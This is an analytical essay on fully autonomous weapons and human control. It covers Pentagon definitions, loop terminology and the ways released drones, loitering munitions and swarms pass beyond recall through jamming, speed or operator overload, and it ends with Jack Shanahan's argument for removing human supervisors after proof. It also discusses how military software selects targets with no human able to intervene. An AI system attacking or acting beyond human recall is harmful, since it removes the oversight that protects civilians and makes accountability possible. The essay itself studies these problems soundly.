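# Fully autonomous weapons that no human can recall: the arguments about keeping human control

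## What is a fully autonomous weapon, and where can a human control it?

An autonomous weapon system can choose and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026), Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that last rewrote American policy on these weapons, told Jordan Schneider that about forty militaries have fielded simple versions since the early 1980s. His standard example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships that can use an algorithm to select and shoot down incoming missiles when there are too many for the crew to handle. Newer versions search for targets far from the people who launched them, and in some cases nobody can call them back. Officers, lawyers, philosophers and diplomats disagree about whether a human still controls such a weapon, and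 at what moment.

Diplomats have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. Most people start from the wording in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which dates from 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as any weapon that, after a person switches it on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Selecting a target means identifying a particular target or group of targets for attack, and engaging it means using force against it. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the revision changed "human operator" to "operator", but this seems to make little difference because the department defines an operator as a person.

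This definition depends only on what is left for a person to do, not on what the weapon is made of, how advanced its software is or whether it flies.

### Three ways to attack a tank

Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy tanks near a road.

She could send a remotely piloted drone. The crew watches the video, finds a tank, confirms the identification and fires. The drone may fly itself for much of the trip, but people make every choice about force. The British government told Parliament in 2012 that its Reaper drones were not autonomous because every use of their weapons depended on commands from the flight crew, in a statement reproduced in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013). The small piloted drones now common in Ukraine need even more people. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts three to six people for one strike, including a pilot, someone watching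 the sensor feeds, an engineer for the payload and a commander who makes the decision.

A pilot might see a tank and launch a guided missile at it. After launch the missile steers itself, and the pilot may have no way to stop it, but a person chose the target. The Pentagon calls such a missile a semi-autonomous weapon. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to the target only after launch, as long as the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will detect only the targets the crew picked.

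The third choice is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it detects something to hit. Horowitz describes one that goes to an area, switches on its seeker and runs images through a classifier until one matches a Russian tank, which it then destroys. The commander chose the area and the target profile, the pattern of sensor data that the weapon treats as a target, but not the specific tank, which she may not have known was there. This weapon meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system.

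The distinction between a missile and a loitering munition is finer than it looks, because it depends on whether the operator selects particular targets or a type of target. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group". The department's own examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a particular model of tank does not qualify.

The boundary also has little to do with recall, which here means any human act after release that stops, diverts or neutralises the weapon before it strikes. Horowitz points out that no human supervises a radar-homing missile of 1980s design once the pilot has fired it, even if the enemy has put the radar on the roof of a school. That missile is semi-autonomous but can't be recalled, while the autonomous Phalanx has a crew standing by who can switch it off. Worries about autonomy and worries about recall therefore apply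 to overlapping but different sets of weapons, and an argument that works against one set may fail against the other.

Weapons in the overlap already exist. *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Christian Enemark's written evidence to a British parliamentary committee, describes the Israeli-made Harpy, which surveys a large area until it detects an enemy radar signal and then crashes into the source. It needs no communication link to do so. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, by León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), reports that about two years ago a swarm of ten drones came down on a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two combatants, probably the first people to die in this way. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. He said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be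 dead."

### The steps of an attack

An attack is a sequence of tasks, and a machine can take over some of them while people do the rest. Armies divide the sequence in various ways, but this section uses six steps.

A person or a machine must first find an object in the area, then identify it (is it a tank or a tractor, and whose is it?), and then track it. The next steps are deciding whether to attack this object, now, with this weapon, and carrying out the strike. The last step is assessing the result, including whether the weapon hit the right thing and whether to attack again. The table shows who does what in the tank example.

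| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Missile sent at a chosen tank | Tank-hunting loitering munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Crew, on video | Pilot, before launch | Software, after release |
| Identify | Crew | Pilot, before launch | Software, by matching images to the target profile |
| Track | Crew, often with software | Missile's seeker | Software |
| Decide | Crew or commander | Pilot, before launch | Commander sets area and type of target; software picks the tank |
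| Strike | Crew fires | Missile homes in | Munition dives |
| Assess | Crew, on video | Pilot or another observer | Another observer, if there is one |

The fourth row matters most to the argument. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon may use software to acquire, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank them, time the shot and guide the weapon in, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. Engineers could therefore automate nearly the whole sequence without producing an autonomous weapon. With the loitering munition, that decision is split between a person, who decides in advance to attack a kind of object in a certain place, and the software, which later selects the particular object.

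Soldiers and diplomats describe the human's position in this sequence in terms of a loop. A human is *in the loop* if the weapon needs his or her approval for each attack. A human *on the loop* watches attacks under way and can veto them, but the weapon goes ahead if nobody objects. A human *out of the loop* can neither approve nor veto an attack. The drone crew is in the loop, the sailors beside a Phalanx running on its algorithm are on the loop, and the commander who has released a loitering munition with no radio link is out of the loop.

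The Pentagon calls a weapon in the middle position an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon system. It is designed so that operators can intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. It still counts as autonomous because it can select and attack targets without them.

Terms like "in the loop" describe a moment in an engagement better than they describe a machine, because a single weapon can move from one category to another in mid-flight. Horowitz describes Ukrainian drones with "last-mile autonomy". A pilot flies the drone until Russian jamming cuts the data link, perhaps in the final kilometre, and the software then carries on to the target. If the pilot had already chosen that target, the drone has done roughly what a guided missile does. But if the software can choose a new one from a library of permitted targets, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon once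 the link is cut.

### The life of a weapon

Even when a commander is out of the loop, she and others have already shaped what the weapon does. Designers of the tank-hunting munition choose its sensors, its warhead, how long it can fly and whether it carries a radio that could receive an order to abort. Developers collect pictures of tanks and of other things, and train the classifier on them. Testers try the munition against decoys, bad weather and jamming, and lawyers review whether armed forces may lawfully use it at all. Much later, planners study an area and set the boundaries and time limit for the munition's operation. The commander then decides to launch, and the munition operates for minutes or hours. Afterwards, investigators can review what it hit, and someone may be held responsible.

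*Release* is the moment when a human launches or activates the weapon and hands the rest of the engagement to it. *Control before release* covers every earlier decision, from the choice of sensor to the order to launch. *Control after release* means supervising the weapon while it operates and being able in practice to intervene. If the weapon cannot be recalled, humans have no control after release and can control the strike only through the decisions they made beforehand. Reviewing the strike afterwards can lead to punishment, compensation and improvements to the next version, but it cannot prevent the harm this strike caused.

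Before release, people can rule out whole classes of error, for instance by confining the munition to a valley with no villages, but they need control after release to respond to what then happens there. The Harpy, for example, has a built-in time limit and geographic boundaries, yet Enemark observes that it apparently has no means of standing down if people unexpectedly come close to the radar, and that an operator cannot always deactivate it from a distance. This matters more during six hours over a suburb than two minutes over open sea, because the scene changes faster and the weapon stays in the air longer.

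### Three duties in the law

These moments matter to lawyers as well as engineers because of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Three of its duties come up often in arguments about human control.

*Distinction* requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian property. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. *Precautions* means that those who plan or decide on an attack must take constant care to spare civilians, for example by checking the target. This rule is in Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

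Some duties are harder to hand over to a weapon than others. Telling a tank from a bus is a problem of recognition, at least in good conditions, although Enemark would object that detecting a rifle-shaped object does not establish who is carrying it or why. Proportionality requires someone to weigh a particular number of likely deaths against a particular military gain, and no formula determines how many deaths are too many. That judgment also depends on facts that may not exist yet when the weapon is launched.

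### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of a dispute with the British Ministry of Defence. A 2011 doctrine note from the ministry said that a drone able to search an area and report what it found was only "a small technical step" from one that could fire based on data from its own sensors, and that this would be legal if the system properly assessed the legal principles. But in March 2013 a defence minister assured the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. The following month Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, questioned this assurance, arguing that "human control" alone excluded nothing because a human would always set some parameters of a mission. The group called instead for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks. It said that the people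 planning an attack should have adequate information about the target, the setting and the likely effects, that a person should start the attack by a positive act, and that those people should be accountable for the outcome.

Three years later, two members of this circle, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, gave the idea its usual form in a briefing for diplomats at the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where states discuss autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016) derives the requirement from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Article 36 (2015)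 had already made this second point to British members of parliament. The premises are modest and hard to reject, which helps explain why the phrase spread. They identify two clear failures of control but leave everything between them open. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that the word "meaningful" is mainly a sign that states still have to work out what control is necessary.

Advocates of human control infer from Article 57 that humans must exercise judgment over each attack, so no weapon may move from one attack to the next without a human order. They concede that the law does not settle in practical terms where one attack ends. Ten drones on one field near Bakhmut could count as one attack, but on a generous enough reading so could ten drones that search a whole district for a day, and the requirement would then involve very little human control. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute,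 also noted that the phrase "meaningful human control" soon circulated without the words "over individual attacks", so people who all endorsed it could mean control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each use of force.

American officials prefer a different formula. Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the formula does not mention individual attacks. Judgment also differs from control. An officer who studies a valley, judges that only tanks are in it, and releases a munition that nobody can stop has fully exercised her judgment, but she may have no control over the attack an hour later.

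The contrast is limited. The Australian Army Research Centre quotes an Article 36 briefing that lists "appropriate" human judgment among phrases for the same or similar concepts. The three requirements of 2013 do not include a power to stop the weapon, so an informed, accountable officer who launches an unrecallable missile at a well-understood target could meet all of them. Roff and Moyes added "a potential for timely intervention", but allowed that another system or process, not necessarily a person, might intervene. The campaigners' phrase is stricter about what a human must know and decide for each attack, but they did not firmly require that a human be able to recall the weapon.

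### The trouble with "fully autonomous"

In February and March 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had a public dispute. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the company had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Horowitz objected to the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", "because nobody knows what they mean" by it, but not to the company's substantive position, which he took to be that language models are not yet reliable enough for such weapons. A reader might take the phrase to cover the Phalanx, which few people want to ban, or only a future machine that goes to war on its own initiative.

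The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which works with the campaign for a ban, describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". Under that definition, a fully autonomous weapon cannot be under meaningful human control. CSIS, which is on the opposite side of the policy debate, states that no one has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, and a few pages later that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Both statements may be defensible, but only if "autonomous" means something different in each.

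The British government that Enemark was addressing had defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of deciding on a course of action without depending on human oversight. No existing weapon comes close to meeting that definition. It was so demanding that ministers could truthfully say Britain neither had nor planned any lethal autonomous weapons, while leaving open the option of weapons that the United States would call autonomous. Enemark urged the government to move towards the American definition. Article 36 (2018) instead advised it to leave the definition alone for the time being and specify what human control Britain meant to keep when it identified targets and applied force to them.

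Even the American definition may change, because in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive that contains it. CSIS wants the new text to count targeting software as a weapon in its own right if it can select targets and direct other machines to strike them. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan (2026) favours updating the existing text over replacing it.

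For a question about recall, the most useful definition of a fully autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon system that no human supervises after release. One can check for supervision by asking who is watching the weapon and what they could do. Under this definition, a Phalanx with its crew beside it is not fully autonomous, but a Harpy that has flown off without a link is. Neither would be fully autonomous under the old British definition. To apply the Harvard clinic's definition to the Harpy, one would first have to ask how much the officer who launched it knew about the ground beneath it.

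## How can a released weapon pass beyond recall?

A released weapon is beyond recall if any one of four conditions is not met. The commander must have a working link to it. Someone who understands what the weapon is about to do must be watching. There must be time for an order to take effect. And the weapon must be able to respond, for instance by climbing away, disarming its warhead or crashing into an empty field.

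A recall link has two channels, one that sends images to the operator and one that carries her orders to the weapon. Engineers can build either without the other. A loitering munition with only a receiver could not show her a bus pulling up beside its target, but she could still call it off if she heard of a ceasefire.

A weapon may receive an abort order and fail to act on it. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, points out that software fails because of mistakes in the code or design errors that make two systems interact badly, rather than by breaking as a mechanical part does. An abort order might work in every test and then do nothing if it arrives just as the munition switches from searching to attacking.

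### No link, or a jammed one

Some weapons cannot be recalled because their designers left out a data link. After the 1991 Gulf War, American engineers developed LOCAAS, a small cruise missile for hunting mobile missile launchers. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, recounts its history in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the think tank CNAS. LOCAAS could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy any target whose signature matched one in its library. Pentagon leaders worried that it would hit the wrong thing, especially over larger areas or on longer missions. Work says a data link could have solved this, but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities. The Pentagon never fielded the weapon.

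Leaving out the radio also makes a weapon harder to jam. The Russian drones that struck the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, according to *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation. This left Ukrainian air defenders with no control signal to jam, but it also meant that the Russians could not call the drones back after launching them.

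If a weapon does have a link to a human operator, its designers must decide in advance what it will do when jamming cuts that link. If it breaks off its attack, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer, but if it carries on, no human can recall it while the jamming lasts. A compromise is to circle for a few minutes to try to regain contact before giving up, although this uses fuel and gives the enemy time to shoot. Armies that expect heavy jamming have a strong reason to let the weapon carry on. The Tyuvik, a light attack drone whose Russian developers announced serial production in May 2025, has a homing system and resists electronic interference, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

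### Too little time

Even with a perfect communications link, an operator cannot recall a weapon that strikes before she can react. The Hornet, a Ukrainian attack drone partly piloted by AI, can hit a target at 200 kilometres an hour (about 56 metres a second), according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. If an operator needs ten seconds to notice a bystander, decide to abort and send the order, the drone travels more than 550 metres in that time. The order will come too late if the bystander appears when the drone is closer than that to its target.

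Ships' defensive guns leave even less time to intervene. The crew of a Phalanx can switch it off, but a missile may arrive so quickly that switching it off only prevents the next engagement.

When only a few seconds pass between release and impact, however, the commander has less need of recall because the scene has little time to change. CNAS gives the example of an air-dropped dispenser that the United States used in Iraq in 2003. It releases 40 submunitions called skeets over a group of armoured vehicles, and each skeet finds and attacks a vehicle within seconds. Work argues against putting a human in the loop because it would take 40 operators, one for each skeet. A bigger problem than staffing is that each operator would have only those few seconds to act.

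### Too many weapons

Sheer numbers can also defeat recall, even if every link works and each weapon leaves plenty of time. The share of an operator's time that her weapons take up is:

Load = weapons × decisions per hour × seconds per decision ÷ 3,600

Suppose, for illustration, that an operator supervises 40 loitering munitions, each munition needs six decisions an hour, and each decision takes her 15 seconds. Her hourly workload is 40 × 6 × 15 = 3,600 seconds, so she is busy for the whole hour and any additional request creates a backlog. With 44 munitions, she receives 24 more requests an hour than she can handle, and the wait for her attention grows by six minutes every hour.

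She would have trouble keeping up well before the load reached 1.0, because requests do not arrive evenly spaced. If they arrive at random, the average wait is load × seconds per decision ÷ (2 × (1 − load)), a standard result in queueing theory.

| Munitions | Load | Average wait before she looks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 seconds |
| 20 | 0.50 | 7.5 seconds |
| 36 | 0.90 | 68 seconds |
| 40 | 1.00 | Grows without limit |

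The effect of a delay depends on whether munitions need an operator's approval to attack or attack unless she vetoes it. Suppose an enemy tank column comes out of a wood, 40 munitions each find a target at the same moment, and she needs about 15 seconds to judge each one. If each attack needs her approval, the last request waits nearly ten minutes, and the tanks may have gone by then. If each attack goes ahead unless she vetoes it within 30 seconds, she has time to judge only two, and the other 38 go ahead even though she nominally has the power to veto them all.

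More operators would help, and so would software that shows the operator only the doubtful cases. But that software would determine which attacks she has a chance to stop. The calculation also optimistically assumes that she gives every picture proper attention for hours.

### Swarms

Recall becomes even harder if the weapons divide the work among themselves. The journalists Harter and Whittell describe an American exercise at Fort Benning in which one person with a laptop gave a swarm of drones its objectives and left the machines to determine the rest.

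In a swarm with no central controller, each drone acts on messages from its neighbours, and the operator may not know which drone is about to attack which target. If she sees a drone heading for a barn with people inside and calls it off, another may take its place because the barn is still on the shared list of targets. She would have to cancel the target and get the cancellation to every drone, including any that had lost contact with the rest.

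Saxon argues that larger and faster swarms will make it impossible, or nearly impossible, to keep human reasoning in the process, and that people will at best be "programmers of the law". He wants designers to slow such weapons to a speed at which people can still apply the law. He seems right about speed but too pessimistic about swarms in general. Drones that coordinate by radio need working links, and those links could also carry a general order to stop, which a single drone with no antenna could not receive. A swarm passes beyond recall if it acts faster than anyone can follow, or if its members carry on after they lose contact.

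### Limits that need no link

Designers can build in limits that work when nobody can reach the weapon. The simplest is a time limit, which needs only an onboard clock that no jammer can reach. If a commander checks a road at noon and gives her munition twenty minutes, it cannot attack at three o'clock based on her judgment at noon. The limit would not protect a family that drives onto the road at five past twelve.

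A geographic limit confines the weapon's search to a set area and keeps it away from nearby villages. It's harder to build than a time limit because the weapon must track its own position, and an enemy can interfere with satellite navigation. The Zaporizhzhia drones carried stored images of the terrain to navigate by landmarks. Even a reliable boundary limits only where the weapon looks for targets, not where its warhead may go off. One of those drones was heading for a gas station when it crashed into a wall and killed three people, according to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, New York Times, 2026).

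With self-deactivation, a weapon that finds nothing to attack disarms or destroys itself, so that it doesn't kill a farmer or a fisherman years later. As early as 1907, a Hague convention prohibited drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. But self-deactivation gives no protection while the weapon is armed, the mechanism may fail, and a drone that shuts down over a city still falls on it.

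A commander can reduce the chance of surprise by making the area smaller and the time shorter. But the munition will then more often return or destroy itself without attacking, particularly when used against the mobile launchers that LOCAAS was supposed to catch. These limits also don't change with events, so if the enemy surrenders inside the area before the time runs out, the munition still attacks.

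Designers could program the munition to break off its attack if its camera detects people near the target. This comes closest to replacing recall because it responds to the scene. However, it relies on the same sort of recognition software whose mistakes human recall is meant to correct.

### Weapons nobody could ever call back

Bullets and unguided bombs cannot be recalled once released. A bullet crosses 300 metres in less than half a second and goes roughly where the soldier aimed it. Unguided bombs can be very inaccurate. According to CNAS, half of the American bombs dropped over Germany in the Second World War fell more than 3,300 feet from the target. But neither weapon selects its own target. The error is in the aim or the fall, and a person decides to use the weapon shortly before it causes harm.

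Naval mines lengthened the time between a weapon's release and its attack. The American CAPTOR mine, which entered service in 1979, sat anchored in deep water and listened for submarines. When it detected a hostile one, it released a homing torpedo with no human involved. Work considers the risk of a mistake to have been extremely low because there were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

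Other weapons searched for their targets. In May 1943 American forces first used the Fido, a torpedo dropped from aircraft that listened for a German submarine and steered towards the noise. A crew fired the Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the early 1980s along a bearing towards an enemy ship. If the missile found nothing on arrival, it began a radar search of all the water the ship could have reached since launch. That area grows with the square of the time. A 30-knot ship could be anywhere in about 700 square nautical miles after half an hour, and in about 2,800 after an hour. The US Navy never used the missile in combat and has retired it.

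For the radar-hunting Harpy, the interval lasts for hours. Saxon observes that the last human decision is to launch it, not to attack any particular radar. In 2015 the manufacturer's spokeswoman told Saxon by email that there was "always a man-in-the-loop" when the company's systems acquired targets, and that the loitering mode did not exist in current systems. But the company's promotional material said that the Harpy "loiters for many hours, detecting and attacking emitting targets."

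The Wren, a German wartime torpedo, homed in on propeller noise. Horowitz and Paul Scharre, one of the main drafters of the Pentagon's 2012 directive, once suggested that if such a weapon counts as autonomous, the whole discussion is "a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud (2015), who wants a ban on weapons that hunt for their own targets, replied that the concern is about the future.

The torpedoes show that being beyond recall has never been enough to make a weapon unacceptable. Applied consistently, a rule that operators must be able to stop every weapon at every moment would exclude artillery shells, and Work adds that it might push commanders towards less precise weapons. But his own history also counts against the idea that nothing has changed. The Pentagon accepted CAPTOR and the Tomahawk but refused to field LOCAAS because the risk of a mistake rose with the area and length of the search,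 so American officials were already treating the matter as one of degree.

### What area, endurance and machine learning add

The 40 skeets work best on a group of vehicles within an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet. LOCAAS would have searched roughly 2,300 times as much ground. A larger area contains more things that a weapon could mistake for targets.

Gubrud explains why designers cannot remove this risk. The weapon's computer scores how closely what its sensors detect matches a stored description. Designers can require a high score before the weapon attacks, but if they required complete certainty it would never hit anything. Suppose that a munition wrongly matches one civilian truck in a hundred, and that each mistake is independent. If it passes 20 trucks before it finds a real launcher, the chance that it attacks a truck first is 18 per cent. If it passes 200, the chance is 87 per cent.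 Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because software that misidentifies one model of truck will probably misidentify it again, and a district may contain many trucks of that model or none.

Long endurance also gives the commander's knowledge of the area more time to go stale.

Machine learning makes it harder to predict what a weapon will attack. Engineers can describe fairly completely what sets off a Harpy, which is a transmitting radar. They can't do this as well for an image classifier, because it derives its own rules from thousands of examples. Kramer notes that this lets AI systems cope with situations that nobody anticipated, but also means that no one can fully predict what they might do. This matters more when no operator can recall the weapon, because the first sign of an unexpected rule may be the explosion.

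### What has happened in Ukraine

News reports often run together final, or "last-mile", guidance onto a target that a pilot chose and independent selection by the software.

Both armies use final guidance in several models of drone, and according to Meduza it was until recently the only large-scale use of machine vision in the war. Soldiers have a practical reason to like it, because they often need only one or two AI-assisted drones per target instead of eight or nine. That finding comes from Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, and was reported in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025).

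Independent selection is much rarer. When that research came out in March 2025, Bondar believed that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine, Nover reports in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a developer who builds drones for Ukraine's National Guard later said that both sides had the capability but that "currently it's not widely employed".

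The best evidence of a fatal case is the Zaporizhzhia attack of 6 July 2026, in which a Russian Molniya drone, flying in a group of about six, killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officials and drone experts concluded that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station and pick out its exact target there, most likely propane tanks. Bondar told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

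The missing antennas and the radio silence show that nobody could have recalled the drone, but a simpler machine that flies to fixed coordinates could have both features too. The evidence that the drone chose its own targets is the small Nvidia computer inside it and especially its unencrypted code, which officials from one side of the war say revealed the kinds of objects it had been trained to attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones from the attacks on the city, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

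Even if every detail is correct, it is debatable whether the drone was "fully autonomous", because someone chose the gas station. If the station was the target, the drone selected only which part of it to hit and might be no more than semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. If the tanks were the target, the drone was autonomous. The drone hit a wall before it reached the station, so neither the person's choice nor the drone's caused the deaths. The case is therefore a weak example of software selecting the wrong victims, but a much clearer example of a weapon that nobody could stop once it had gone wrong.

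The evidence is thinner for the drone attack near Bakhmut, which may have killed the first people to die in this way. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes what appears to be the same event, a test around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, just west of Bakhmut, in which operators switched drones to "Terminator mode", but treats the account as unconfirmed. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), the story became public when a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry spoke to New Scientist. He may well be right, but a drone maker has an interest in claiming to be first, and no wreckage or code has become public.

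Other accounts establish less than their headlines suggest. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) relayed battlefield reports of Ukrainian drones that coordinated their attacks. Software that decides when and how to attack does not necessarily select the target. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets. This is an official's statement about his own side's programme, and there are no reports so far that these tests have killed anyone.

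### Other wars

The public record is even poorer outside Ukraine. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller writes that weapons "with a fully autonomous mode" have been used offensively in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, but this doesn't establish whether anyone switched that mode on. Heller concedes the same uncertainty about two drones in Ukraine, the Russian Lancet and the Ukrainian Punisher, because a human normally supervises their missions.

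Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, describes a growing deployment of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. The article describes drone strikes in Ukraine and Sudan but gives no evidence about who or what selected the targets. A piloted drone and an autonomous one can leave the same crater, and investigators in Zaporizhzhia could learn more only because some of the drones failed to explode and the computer was unencrypted.

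## What does Jack Shanahan argue about human control?

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, expects people to have less and less control over weapons after release. He has tried to set out what the Pentagon should do before it removes humans from a weapon's operation.

Shanahan left the military in 2020 after 36 years, according to Just Security's *Lt. Gen. (ret.) John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*. He founded Project Maven, the Pentagon's first operational AI programme, which used software to pick out objects in drone footage. Many Google employees protested against their company's part in Maven, according to Fortune (2026). Shanahan then became the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which worked to spread AI across the rest of the department. He is now a consultant and think-tank fellow, and takes part in unofficial talks between American and Chinese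 experts, according to CNAS's *Jack Shanahan* (2026). In *Wartime Kill Decisions* (2025), a public debate, he and Michael Horowitz argued the side of AI against a former Marine officer and an adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross.

### The life-cycle argument

His fullest statement about weapons is Shanahan's *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy*, a short 2025 paper meant to influence the next National Defense Strategy. Much of it urges the Pentagon to adopt autonomous systems faster, partly because China and Russia are developing their own. But it also sets conditions, and these contain an argument about human control. Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows:

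1. Armed forces will field autonomous weapons in large numbers, because the possible gains in speed, scale and precision are too great to ignore.
2. As these weapons spread, people will be less and less able to intervene while they operate.
3. The goals and limits that people set earlier will still shape what a weapon does in the field.
4. The Pentagon must prove that a weapon performs as intended long before it deploys the weapon, and even longer before it removes humans.
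5. Commanders remain responsible for using the weapon, so they must know its limits, how it fails and whether anyone can recall it.

Jack Shanahan concludes that humans may give up control of a weapon after releasing it if the Pentagon has proved that the particular weapon works within limits humans have set, and if a commander answers for launching it.

Shanahan never writes that humans could be removed from control. That is an inference, mainly from his demand for proof. If he thought humans always had to stay, he would have little reason to say how much proof is needed before removing them.

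The paper says that the balance between human and machine decisions will vary with the mission, the pace of battle and the maturity of the technology. It does not call human control non-negotiable. People would have less control after a weapon is released, but their role would still extend beyond design and development. Officers would still write the rules of engagement, lawyers would still review the weapon, and a commander would still choose when and where to use it.

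The paper's advice on recall is also weaker than it first appears. Commanders must know "if and how" they can recall, divert or neutralise a weapon after launch. Like the campaigners of 2013, Shanahan asks that commanders be informed, but not that they be able to stop the weapon.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the third premise to the conclusion. Human guidance given early on has physical consequences later, but this is equally true of a landmine. Justifying the supervisor's removal would require showing that earlier choices can replace what she does now, including her response to things nobody foresaw. The paper assumes that good engineering and testing can achieve this for at least some weapons.

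### A forecast, a permission or a warning?

The claim that humans could later leave the operation of a weapon might mean three things, and the paper gives some support to each.

Shanahan's argument is partly a forecast. He writes that the ability of humans to intervene will become "increasingly limited", and that thousands of systems will operate at once under constant attack, some of them without human intervention. He expects this but isn't recommending it. His reasons are jamming, speed and the number of systems, which are much the same reasons that some weapons already can't be recalled.

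Shanahan would let humans step back, as he forecasts they will, if the Pentagon has shown that a system works and has trained people to understand it. He also argues that no advanced AI system, and especially no autonomous weapon, should be used for the first time in combat. Such systems must first go through training, experiments, exercises and wargames.

Shanahan also warns that machines reacting in milliseconds could bypass the slower human checks that normally prevent a crisis from escalating. He describes the problems of control, opacity and accountability as "persistent features of the technology" that nobody will solve permanently.

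Shanahan's forecast is hard to reconcile with his conditions for allowing these weapons, because jamming and the speed of battle would push people out of the operation whether or not anyone had finished the tests. The conditions therefore matter only if someone has the power to refuse an unproven weapon and is willing to do so during a war. For that refusal, Shanahan relies on the senior-level reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires.

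His later remarks suggest that he has become less confident about this. In *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, the transcript of a Council on Foreign Relations panel held more than three months into the American war with Iran that began in February 2026, he said that frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, were going straight from commercial companies into combat. He was not convinced that anyone had independently evaluated them first, and would have preferred a period of experiments. The models were helping people analyse intelligence and rank targets, not steering weapons, but the practice he described still breaks his rule against first use in combat. He liked about 80 per cent of the Pentagon's AI strategy memo of January 2026, but objected to its message of going fast no matter what.

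So the best reading is probably a forecast with a permission attached, which he increasingly delivers as a warning.

### What would count as proof?

Shanahan argues that data, rather than instinct, should determine what error rate is acceptable. When an audience member at the panel asked how to compare the error rates of humans and machines, he replied that people tend to forget how often humans err and to expect machines to be infallible. He wants to measure how well humans perform, how well machines perform, and how well they perform together.

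The third measurement matters most for deciding whether to remove the supervisor. Suppose that in 1,000 attacks a human crew working alone would hit the wrong target 15 times, the software alone 10 times, and the software with a supervisor who can veto it 6 times. The software makes fewer errors than the crew, but removing the supervisor would still raise the number of wrong attacks from 6 to 10. So showing that machines outperform humans doesn't show that they should work without them. If the supervisor made things worse, perhaps by vetoing good attacks and allowing bad ones, the same comparison would favour removing her.

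Shanahan notes in the life-cycle paper that "substantial and sustained human intervention" has made up for systems that were poorly designed for the people using them. A weapon may have a good record because its crew kept correcting it, and that record would be weak evidence of how it behaves with no crew.

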